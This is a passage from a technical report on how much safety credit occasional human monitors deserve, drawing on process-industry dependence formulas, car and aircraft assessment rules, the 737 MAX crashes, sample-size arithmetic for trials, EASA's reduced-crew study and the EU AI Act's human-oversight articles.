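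Taken literally, the last condition excludes nearly all part-time monitoring, since the person is usually doing something else. A less strict rule would allow other work that the person can drop at once when the alarm sounds. An operator reading a manual could meet that rule, but one supervising a fuel delivery from a ship might not. The 2009 review found that operators commonly ran the plant and answered high-level alarms as well. Chambers and colleagues considered 0.3 a reasonable failure probability for one site, provided the operator had nothing else to do at the time.

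### Two checks that fail together

Checks are often dependent, like repeated looks by the same person, so adding a second check may earn less credit than multiplying the failure rates would imply. Two checks that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred only if they are independent.

The 1983 nuclear handbook corrects for repeated looks with the high-dependence formula from its Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence. In the table, k is the probability that the second check would fail by itself. With k = 0.1 and high dependence, the probability that both checks fail is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055.

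| Dependence | Chance that the second check fails after the first | Both fail | One overflow in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k = 0.10 | 0.010 | 1,000 years |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 = 0.145 | 0.0145 | 690 years |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 = 0.23 | 0.023 | 440 years |
| High | (1 + k)/2 = 0.55 | 0.055 | 180 years |
| Complete | 1 | 0.100 | 100 years |

With high dependence, the second check reduces risk by a factor of 1.8 instead of 10. Five of the fuel-storage studies multiplied the failure probabilities of two layers, 0.19 each, to get 0.036. If the same operator answers both alarms and the two responses are highly dependent, the correct figure is about 0.073, even if the alarm equipment is fully independent.

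The formulas have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for its dependence levels and itself recommended revising them, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years. They estimated dependence from students' errors on a simplified nuclear simulator. On a scale where THERP's high level is 50%, their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The list includes only pairs that failed together at least once, so it probably overstates dependence in general. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. The figure of 0.055 is therefore reasonable as a warning about dependence, but it measures dependence poorly.

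### Sharing a display with the automation

THERP deals with dependence between successive human actions, but dependence also arises between a person and a machine. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, explain that two actions are dependent if they rely on the same procedure or source of information, because a failure of the first is evidence that the shared procedure or source is bad.

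Suppose that an automatic shutdown and an operator each miss one hazard in ten, and both rely on the same level sensor. In 5% of hazards the sensor reads normal, so both miss the problem. In the other 95%, each misses about 5.3% of hazards independently, which brings each one's total to 10%. The chance that both fail is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

An assessor who assumed independence would have estimated 0.01. Better training can't solve this, because even an operator who always responded correctly to accurate readings would still miss the 5% of hazards that the sensor doesn't show. The stuck gauge at Buncefield made both the display and its alarms useless in this way. A separate sensor would help.

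But separate sensors don't guarantee independence. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses AI models that write software and check it for security flaws, and uses a general formula:

chance that both fail = (first failure rate × second failure rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail in the same situations. In the sensor example it is about 0.043, more than four times the product of the two failure rates. It is usually positive even for separate teams, because some cases are hard for everyone. For example, a stationary car on a dark motorway is hard for both a driver and an automatic braking system to recognise in time.

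Ghanem also argues that people who see the machine's assessment before forming their own are no longer independent of it. An operator who sees a green "level normal" before the raw reading may be less likely to question that assessment. Having the operator judge the reading first could preserve some independence, but a part-time monitor called to an emergency may not have time to do so.

### Controllability in cars

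ISO 26262, the standard covering hazards from malfunctions in cars' electrical and electronic systems, includes the driver's response in its risk classification. The analyst rates how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it (controllability). The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest.

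| Controllability class | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm | Level for a life-threatening hazard in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No ASIL |
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |

Moving this hazard from C3 to C2 relaxes the target for random hardware failures from one per 100 million hours to one per 10 million. Drivers and plant operators therefore get about the same credit, a factor of ten, for succeeding about 90% of the time.

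The standard assumes a driver who is licensed, fit to drive and taking due care. That assumption suits a driver steering by hand better than one who has been told they may read email. In Volvo's test-track experiments, 28% of supervising drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it. Because only 72% avoided it, the hazard would fall in C3 and the drivers would earn no reduction. The comparison is only illustrative because those cars had no malfunction, but it shows that a class assigned for ordinary driving shouldn't be copied to the same car in automated mode.

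### Crew action in aircraft

Aircraft assessors classify each failure by its worst effect. A "major" failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. When choosing the class, the manufacturer usually considers how pilots would respond, because a failure that they can easily correct has a milder effect.

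FAA guidance from 1988 let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, provided among other things that the design minimised crew errors. Under European guidance, the analyst may set the probability of a correct response to one if the crew can recognise the failure and the response doesn't cause excessive workload. If this assumption changes a failure from catastrophic to major, the acceptable frequency rises by a factor of 10,000, whereas a chemical plant would get a factor of 10 for its operator's response.

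### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after pilots did not respond as the safety assessment had assumed. New software on the aircraft, called MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It used only one sensor to measure that angle, so a faulty sensor could trigger it in normal flight. If the pilots countered it with the electric trim switches and the sensor still showed a steep angle, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

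Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing had used, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to remove any extra force on the controls.
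- Pilots follow the emergency procedure they have memorised.

Boeing checked the classification with pilots in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, so they saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor. The false data that triggered MCAS would also have set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. These misled the pilots who were supposed to correct the automation, so the test left out most of what made the problem hard to diagnose.

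On one Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The crew eventually used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, trimmed by hand and landed. On the aircraft's next flight, with a different crew, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died.

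The FAA then issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew with the same kind of failure discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. The software pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died. The crew had identified the problem but still couldn't get the aircraft back under control.

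Three flights are too few to calculate a failure rate, and crews may have handled similar faults that never drew attention. But at the process industry's failure rate of 0.1, two or more failures in three flights would happen less than 3% of the time, so even that rate seems to give crews too much credit here.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and other manufacturers to reassess designs that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany the failure. It also asked for tested methods for checking such assumptions, and for systems that show pilots what to deal with first.

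### What changed afterwards

Boeing's redesign of MCAS relies less on the pilots. According to testimony by the FAA's deputy administrator (reported in Air101, 2019), the new version compares both sensors, does not operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and acts only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, the FAA also required an alert when the sensor readings differ, revised checklists and new pilot training.

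The rules for other aircraft changed more slowly. In December 2020, the US Congress directed the FAA to carry out the NTSB's recommendation on reassessing other airliners. It also required new designs to have alerting systems that help crews set priorities, but later exempted the remaining 737 MAX versions if Boeing made further safety improvements. In August 2024, the FAA revised its system safety rule and replaced the 1988 guidance, bringing both closer to Europe's. This makes the analysis more consistent across countries, but the European approach still doesn't estimate how often crews will fail.

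### Uncertain numbers and hidden ones

Some specialists distrust any numerical estimate of human reliability. A joint study by the FAA and industry in 2002 found no method for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. Chambers warns that concentrating on the estimate can distract engineers from preventing the error or limiting its effects. Company practice supports this distrust, since it ranges from giving human intervention no credit to giving it a factor of 100.

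But an assessment that leaves out the probability of human error still assumes one. Boeing's analysis effectively treated a correct pilot response as certain, and nobody had to defend that assumption because it was never written down as a failure probability. If the analysis had stated that pilots would fail less than once in 1,000 times, a reviewer could have asked for the evidence. Chambers and colleagues also encourage analysts to use human error estimates, provided they choose a suitable method and apply it properly, because the estimates add to the understanding of risk.

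A rough number is useful as long as the analyst tests how much the decision depends on it. Suppose the company will accept one overflow of the tank in 50 years. If the operator's failure probability is 0.1, the tank overflows once in 100 years, which is acceptable, but at 0.3 it overflows once in 33 years, which isn't. If nobody can tell which figure is right, the company shouldn't rely on the operator alone. Adding an independent automatic shutoff that fails one time in ten brings the frequency to one in 100 years even if the operator never responds, so the decision no longer depends on the operator's failure probability. Only one of the 15 fuel-storage studies varied any of its inputs this way.

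### When credit should be zero

A human response should earn no credit in any of these cases:

- **The same person caused the problem.** Bridges and colleagues exclude this because the fatigue, distraction or misunderstanding behind the first error may still be present. One of their own examples seems to break the rule, since it credits an operator's response after an operator has failed to switch storage tanks in time. That is defensible only if a different person responds.
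- **The person depends on whatever has failed.** This includes a screen that shows only the faulty sensor's data, and a stop button that works through the crashed computer.
- **The person must diagnose an unfamiliar fault.** Bridges and colleagues exclude such cases from LOPA altogether.
- **A slow operator could not finish in time**, or nobody has a duty to be available.
- **The estimated failure probability is above 0.1.** This is a process-industry convention. It discards some real benefit, since a response that fails three times in ten still prevents most accidents, but it also stops a company from multiplying several weak safeguards until they look like a strong one.

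Zero credit means that the design must be safe enough even if nobody responds. It isn't a reason to remove the operator, who can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown or, like the first Lion Air crew, save everyone on board.

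## How can reliance on an occasional human be tested and certified?

A company that wants safety credit for a human response has to show that ordinary users, caught off guard after a long uneventful spell, will act correctly and in time. A trial with a few volunteers who know a failure is coming doesn't show this, however well they do. The company needs longer trials with more people and failures they don't expect, and it has to keep checking how users respond once the system is in use.

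### From the claim to the evidence

Testing starts with a claim specific enough for a trial to disprove. For example, the claim might be that when a fuel leak sets off an alarm at night, a ship's on-call engineer shuts down the correct engine within six minutes at least 90% of the time.

| Evidence | What it would look like for the engineer | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Task analysis | Every step from waking to stopping the engine, with its time | Leaving out the walk from the cabin |
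| Representative users | Engineers from several ships, including new and tired ones | Using the company's instructors |
| Realistic duration | Weeks of normal duty before the test | Testing on the first night aboard |
| Unexpected failure | An unannounced alarm | Telling the crew which night to expect it |
| Measured outcome | The right engine stopped within six minutes | Timing only how soon the engineer silences the alarm |
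| Monitoring in service | Response times to real alarms, year after year | Recording only accidents |

Task analysis comes first because it takes little effort and can be enough to show that a person cannot respond in time. If waking takes one minute, the walk two, finding the leak two and a half, and stopping the engine one, the response takes six and a half minutes. If less time than that is available, no trial is needed.

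Strong evidence of one kind doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a thousand trials with instructors would show only how well instructors perform. Some judgements, such as whether a simulated leak is realistic enough, are partly subjective. Wiggins (2024), in *Human Factors in Functional Safety Assessment*, therefore proposes that a group of assessors with different backgrounds make these judgements, and that the assessors be more independent of the project when the design is novel or the organisation is complex.

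### Why the first surprise counts most

Someone who saw the automation fail ten minutes ago checks it more often, stays closer to the controls and knows what the alarm means. This helps explain why people in Zhang's data took over faster the second time. Failures in real use are rare, so a participant's response to the first failure is the best measure of the performance claimed in the safety case.

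Surprise affects even highly trained people. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a flight simulator on emergencies that airlines practise routinely, such as a stall. The pilots responded quickly and similarly when an emergency came as it did in training, but more slowly and with far more variation when the same emergency came unexpectedly.

Short trials also overstate how well people will monitor a system, because complacency takes time to develop. In a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in half an hour. People who also had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than if it came in the first ten. A 15-minute demonstration would have measured them at their best. Volunteers in trials also know that someone is watching, and they have usually slept well and left their phones outside.

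A better trial lets the automation work perfectly for a realistic period and then gives each person one critical failure at an unpredictable moment. Participants must consent, but the researcher can tell them only that unspecified events may occur and explain the real purpose afterwards. Further failures with the same people are useful for comparing two alarm sounds or seeing how quickly people learn, but they shouldn't be counted as evidence for the claim.

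### How many trials are enough?

If people succeed with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is pⁿ. The company can claim a success rate of at least p, with 95% confidence, if a perfect run would happen no more than 5% of the time at any lower rate. The number of trials it needs is therefore:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(p)

Twenty successes in 20 trials support a success rate of only about 86%, less than the 90% needed to justify a tenfold reduction in risk.

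| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If only each person's first surprise counts, 299 trials need 299 people. Ten drivers who each take over 30 times would produce 300 results, but these wouldn't be independent, because a driver who does well the first time will probably do well every time. Real results can also fall below every target in the table. In Volvo's experiments, 55 of 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, which supports a success rate of at least about 63%.

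With a small test, the company also risks being refused approval for a design that deserves it. If its users really succeed 95% of the time, they have only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. Requiring 46 trials and allowing one failure raises the chance of passing to 32%. For users who succeed 99% of the time, the same change raises it from 75% to 92%.

The company has to fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance and report every attempt. A system with a true success rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-trial test. If the company could repeat the test up to ten times without reporting failed attempts, the system would have a 38% chance of passing at least once.

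A good overall figure can also hide poor performance in one group. If 280 of the 299 participants are under 50, the trial provides little evidence about older drivers, and the company should recruit more of them or narrow its claim.

### What simulators and field data can add

A simulator lets researchers stage failures that would be too dangerous on a road or in a reactor, and repeat the same failure with every crew. Its weakness is that participants face no physical danger or real schedule pressure, so they may respond differently than they would in actual operation. Researchers can check how much this matters by running a few milder failures both in the simulator and on a test track, then comparing the responses.

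Software can draw response times from a trial and simulate the handover at thousands of combinations of speed and traffic to show the designer which ones leave too little time. The simulation adds no information about people, though, so if the trial had 20 drivers, ten thousand runs still rely on the response times of those 20.

Field data, collected from real users over months or years, are the best evidence of how often the automation needs help, but it takes a lot of data to show that serious failures are rare. If a fleet runs for T hours without a serious failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/T. To show a rate below one per million hours, it needs three million hours without a serious failure. A hundred thousand cars driven for an hour a day would reach that in a month, while a thousand would take more than eight years. There are even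 fewer ships and reactors to collect data from.

A million hours in which the automation never needed help are excellent evidence that it is reliable, but no evidence that a person would respond well if it did. The company has to count demands, meaning the occasions when someone had to act, and how many of them ended well. Seeded test events can add more demands where this is safe.

### Control rooms, flight decks and cars

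Nuclear, aviation and vehicle regulators collect this evidence in different ways.

| | Nuclear control room (US) | Airliner flight deck | Car under UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the tests | Operating crews in a full simulator | Pilots in mock-ups, simulators and aircraft | Mostly professional test drivers |
| What the assessor looks for | The crew keeps the plant within its safety limits | A trained crew can do every task the equipment requires | The car warns, hands over and falls back as required |
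| Fixed sample size | No | No | No |
| After approval | Performance monitoring and regular crew testing | Fault reports and mandatory fixes | The maker's reports to the authority |

The nuclear approach comes closest to testing directly whether operators can be relied on. *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* (Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes, 2020) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews 12 elements of a plant's human factors programme, from operating experience and task analysis to monitoring after the plant opens. The verification and validation element includes integrated system validation, in which complete crews run the finished control room through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents. The guidance, NUREG-0711, warns against testing with designers, people who took part in earlier tests, or crews picked for being especially good. The applicant sets pass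 marks beforehand and must leave a margin, since crews in a real plant will vary more than crews in the test.

Integrated system validation is weaker in sample size and in testing responses to surprise, because a plant may have only five or six crews, and crews expect a failure when they enter a simulator. Higgins and colleagues found the guidance adequate for validating adaptive automation in general, but insufficient for reviewing what triggers a change in automation and which tasks each setting leaves to the operator.

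For airliners, section 25.1302 of the US and European design rules requires the manufacturer to show that qualified, trained crews can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment. Controls and information must suit the urgency and frequency of the task, the equipment must behave predictably, and the crew must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage reasonably foreseeable errors. This last requirement excludes errors of skill in flying by hand, so it does little to address the loss of those skills.

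A manufacturer can show compliance by similarity to an approved design, by analysis, or by tests with pilots. Novel and complex features get closer scrutiny. Because the rule sets no required success rate, this process works well for finding confusing displays but doesn't reliably show how often a crew will miss a failure.

UN vehicle rules combine an audit of the maker's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from cars in use. *From UN R79 to UN R171* (Flix, Lujan Tutusaus and Hidalgo, 2026) places the Level 2 regulation within this framework, as a step between older driver-assistance rules and those for automated cars. The physical tests can confirm that a warning comes within five seconds, but they don't measure how many owners would respond to it. That evidence has to come from the maker's own studies, which the authority audits, and from cars in use. Of the three approaches,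 the UN's could gather by far the most field data, because there are so many cars. But much of that data arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk, and its quality depends on the cars' recorders, which lost much of the evidence from the BlueCruise crashes.

A sensible approach for part-time monitoring would combine the nuclear industry's complete crews and preset pass marks, aviation's close look at novel features, and the car industry's reporting. It would also require surprise events and sufficiently large samples, which none of the three industries requires.

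### Human Readiness Levels

Human Readiness Levels, an American standard since 2021, are a scale from 1 to 9 for how ready a system is for the people who will use it. The scale is modelled on NASA's technology readiness scale, which engineers often use to rate a technology from basic principles to proven use. At levels 1 to 3, the project team works out what people will need. At levels 4 to 6, the team tests prototypes with increasing realism, and at levels 7 to 9 it tests the finished system with representative users and then follows it in operation. Level 9 requires successful use across the whole range of operating conditions, with systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together.

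Comparing the two scales can show that a project's technology is ahead of its human readiness. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, rated an autonomous ferry that staff on shore would supervise. The technology had reached level 4 or 5, but the project only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. The team had done a lot of human factors work but had not documented it systematically. Johnsen and Aminoff filled the gaps in the first two levels by adding to the existing material, so the low score partly reflected poor records.

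The standard lists questions for each level but doesn't prescribe methods, and experts decide whether the answers are good enough, so two projects could reach level 7 with very different evidence. A level also can't be converted into a failure probability. The scale is useful for planning and for stopping a project that has left considering its users until the end, but an assessor deciding on safety credit still needs the trial results.

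### The minimum-crew study

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. Under the proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots could fly some of these routes by themselves. EASA required the arrangement to be as safe as current two-pilot flying, and it commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether it could be.

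*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares the two arrangements in about 25 situations, from a routine handover to a hijacking. It draws on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a trial in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Each crew had one flight with a passenger who fell ill and one with two hydraulic failures. The pilots knew that something would cut the rest period short, and nobody slept. The captain waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar and was back in the cockpit about two minutes after the other pilot called.

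Even under these gentle conditions, problems arose. In eight of the 18 flights the lone pilot chose to divert without waiting for the captain, and four of those choices changed once the captain was back. One pilot picked Lisbon and realised only while briefing the captain that crosswinds had already closed it. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed because a second warning came on.

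A returning captain was supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering from sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. During those 15 minutes the captain could watch and listen but not act or help make decisions. In 11 of the 18 flights, the captain didn't fully follow this rule. Several pilots called the rule artificial, which is fair because these captains were wide awake. But a captain who really had been asleep might feel the same urge to help and be less fit to do so.

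The pilots also said that the simulator didn't reproduce their reluctance to wake a captain unnecessarily. Some said they would probably have waited longer to call on a real flight. Even in the simulator, five of the nine waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate diversion.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a trial that came closer to the design a safety claim needs. Pilots arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning, and researchers didn't tell them that the rest period might end early. The first officer slept in the cockpit. In three crews, an airport closure forced the captain to wake the first officer after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the first officer rested for the planned two and a half hours, and the fire started 40 minutes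 after the rest ended.

The two groups dealt with the fire about equally fast. But in one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer didn't feel fit to act, and the captain had to do everything alone. Fischer and colleagues had planned to test ten crews, each flying both versions, but could recruit only five, who flew one version each. Three successes in three trials support a success rate of only 37%, so the similar times are little evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. Zon and Roelen reasonably gave more weight to earlier research, in which sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes.

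Small trials are better at finding hazards than at ruling them out. One overlooked airport closure is enough to show that a lone pilot can make an error that lasts until a colleague returns. Even if all nine crews had performed perfectly, the results would have supported a success rate of only 72%. Niedermeier and Buch accepted this limit and presented their results as a search for hazards, without estimating how likely each hazard was.

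**What the study concluded.** Zon and Roelen found that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. They named three main obstacles.

- *Noticing that the lone pilot is incapacitated.* In a 1971 simulation, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. No single instrument can detect every form of it. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they would then find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.
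- *Catching the lone pilot's mistakes.* Software could check some predictable actions, but the study found no replacement for a second pilot's judgement.
- *Waking up.* It is unclear which decisions a pilot can safely make in the first half hour. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.

The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours. In the A320 trial, four of the five crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

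The study puts the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation in pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, presumably per flight hour. If regulators applied the limit for catastrophic equipment failures, one per billion flight hours, the automation and the waking pilot together could fail in at most one in 1,000 such emergencies. Demonstrating that by trials alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure.

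Airbus, Dassault and Embraer belonged to the study's consultation group, according to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025). Manufacturers argued that new cockpit systems, procedures and training would make up for the missing pilot. They told the researchers that the aircraft would monitor the lone pilot, but gave no details about how the equipment would work or what it could detect. One also suggested regular visits by cabin crew.

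EASA's conclusion, which AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) quotes, takes the current cockpit design as its reference, so manufacturers could fairly object that the study didn't assess the cockpits they intend to build. But an assessor can't give credit for equipment that the applicant won't describe. Manufacturers can still return with evidence, and the study sets out fairly precisely what they would have to demonstrate.

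By January 2025, EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and warn of security threats, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

Existing flights provide only limited evidence. Simons and Maher (2025), in an aeromedical paper hosted by a pilots' union, argue that data from long flights with extra pilots can't predict boredom or sleep inertia under the new arrangement. The union has an interest in keeping two pilots at the controls, but the objection is sound because the pilot at the controls on those flights normally has a colleague there too. European airlines already let one pilot nap in the cockpit while the other flies, which is closer to the proposal,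 but those naps last at most 45 minutes, so they don't show what happens in a pilot's second hour alone.

### When to review or withdraw approval

No affordable trial will settle a claim of 99.9% reliability, so approval has to depend partly on performance in service. Aviation's rules for flying twin-engine airliners far from any airport are a good model. Under US rules, an airline must review its operations if engines shut down in flight more than 0.05 times per 1,000 engine hours on routes up to two hours from a diversion airport. On most routes beyond three hours, the limit is 0.02. The airline must report to the FAA within 30 days. Everyone knows the limits beforehand, and they are stricter where a failure would be more dangerous.

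A regulator could treat human responses the same way. Suppose approval assumed that people succeed 90% of the time. Seven or more failures in the first 30 demands would occur only about 3% of the time if that assumption is right, but 84% of the time if the true success rate is 70%. Seven failures would therefore be a reasonable trigger for review if each failure is minor, but not if a single failure could kill somebody.

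Several other events should also reopen the approval:

- Someone fails to respond to a real emergency and causes serious harm, or nearly does.
- The automation needs help much more often, or gives much less notice, than the trials assumed.
- A software update changes the alerts, the handover or what the machine leaves to the person.
- The users change, for example when a system tested with professional drivers goes on sale to the public.
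- Users find a way around the attention check.
- The operator stops collecting the data, or can't say how many demands there were.

A fix to a driver-monitoring system needs its own evidence that it works. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it, and a software update added more warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it had crashed. Testing the update before release on drivers faced with an unexpected event might have answered that question sooner.

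After a review, the regulator can restrict a system instead of banning it, by lowering the maximum speed, shortening the time a person spends alone, or limiting the system to places where failures develop slowly. It can also start with a narrow approval and widen it as the record grows. One pilot in the A350 trial suggested trying the new arrangement only in a defined airspace such as the North Atlantic routes, where traffic is professional and controllers can send written messages.

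A regulator can credibly threaten to withdraw an approval only if the operator can go back to the old arrangement. A ship with enough engineers can return to a manned engine room the same night. An airline that has built its schedules around two pilots and no longer employs a third would have to cancel flights, and would press the regulator hard not to withdraw the approval. The approval should therefore require the operator to keep a workable plan for running without it.

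## What do rules for AI systems require of human overseers?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. But it sets no figures for how often they must check the system, how fast they must respond or how many errors they must catch. A company could meet the Act's literal requirements and still know very little about whether its overseers would prevent harm.

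The Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, border control and safety functions in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Annex I lists laws on products that may contain AI, such as medical devices and lifts. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the rules on AI in Annex I products.

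Cars, aircraft, ships and trains have their own EU safety laws, so the AI Act's article on human oversight doesn't apply to them directly. The EU must take that article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For now, a carmaker whose Level 2 system relies on the driver must comply with UN Regulation 171.

### Duties of providers and deployers

Article 14 covers the provider. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate, the system must enable the overseer to:

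- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

For systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second check adds much less if it isn't independent of the first.

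The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to use the system as the instructions direct and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk even when used as instructed, report serious incidents immediately, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a system that rarely fails. If a system needs human intervention once a year on average, a six-month log has about a 39% chance of containing at least one case.

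Article 14's requirement on automation bias is weak because awareness of a bias seldom removes it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite research in which people with imperfect decision aids missed problems that the aid didn't flag and followed its wrong advice. Experts made the same errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. A provider could arguably meet the requirement with an on-screen warning. Inserting wrong outputs and counting how many the overseers accept would show whether the warning had any effect, but the article doesn't require such a test.

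### What is missing for part-time duties

Other industries have at least some rules on the details that the two articles leave open.

| What a part-time duty needs | Articles 14 and 26 | A rule from another field |
|---|---|---|
| A check interval | Monitoring based on the provider's instructions | A ship's officer tests the autopilot at least once a watch |
| A response time | A way to stop the system, with no time limit | A Level 3 car must escalate its takeover request within four seconds |
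| A workload limit | "Necessary support" for the overseer | China's guidelines require one remote operator for every three driverless taxis |
| A test of the overseer | Competence and training, with no pass mark | US nuclear plants set pass marks before they test their crews |
| Recent practice | No rule | US reactor operators work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |

A single check interval would make little sense for both hiring software and a gas network, and the Act leaves room for specific figures. The provider must describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and the deployer must follow those instructions. For example, if the instructions for an AI system that controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks required someone to compare the dose with an independent meter every 30 minutes, the deployer would have to arrange it. But a provider has little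 commercial reason to write such a demanding instruction if a competitor requires only "appropriate monitoring".

### Standards in preparation

A European standard could fill some of these gaps. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The candidate standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in early October 2026. The German standards body DIN published the draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The German engineering association VDE describes an earlier plan to combine oversight, logging and transparency in one standard.

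According to DIN, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft may therefore be less useful to a hospital deciding how many people to put on a night shift than to the company that sold the hospital its software.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 is closer to completion. DIN invited comments on a draft until February 2026 (*Information technology*, 2025). ISO's English catalogue page for *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* lists the standard as under publication, but the French page shows the final draft still awaiting approval. The standard applies to all types of organisations and throughout a system's life. But it offers guidance rather than firm requirements, so an assessor can't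 fail a company against it.

ISO/IEC 42105 extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable. TS 8200 covers how an operator can observe the system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, and what resources that transfer uses. The same problems arise when a driver takes over from an automated car. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14.

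### Air traffic control as a worked example

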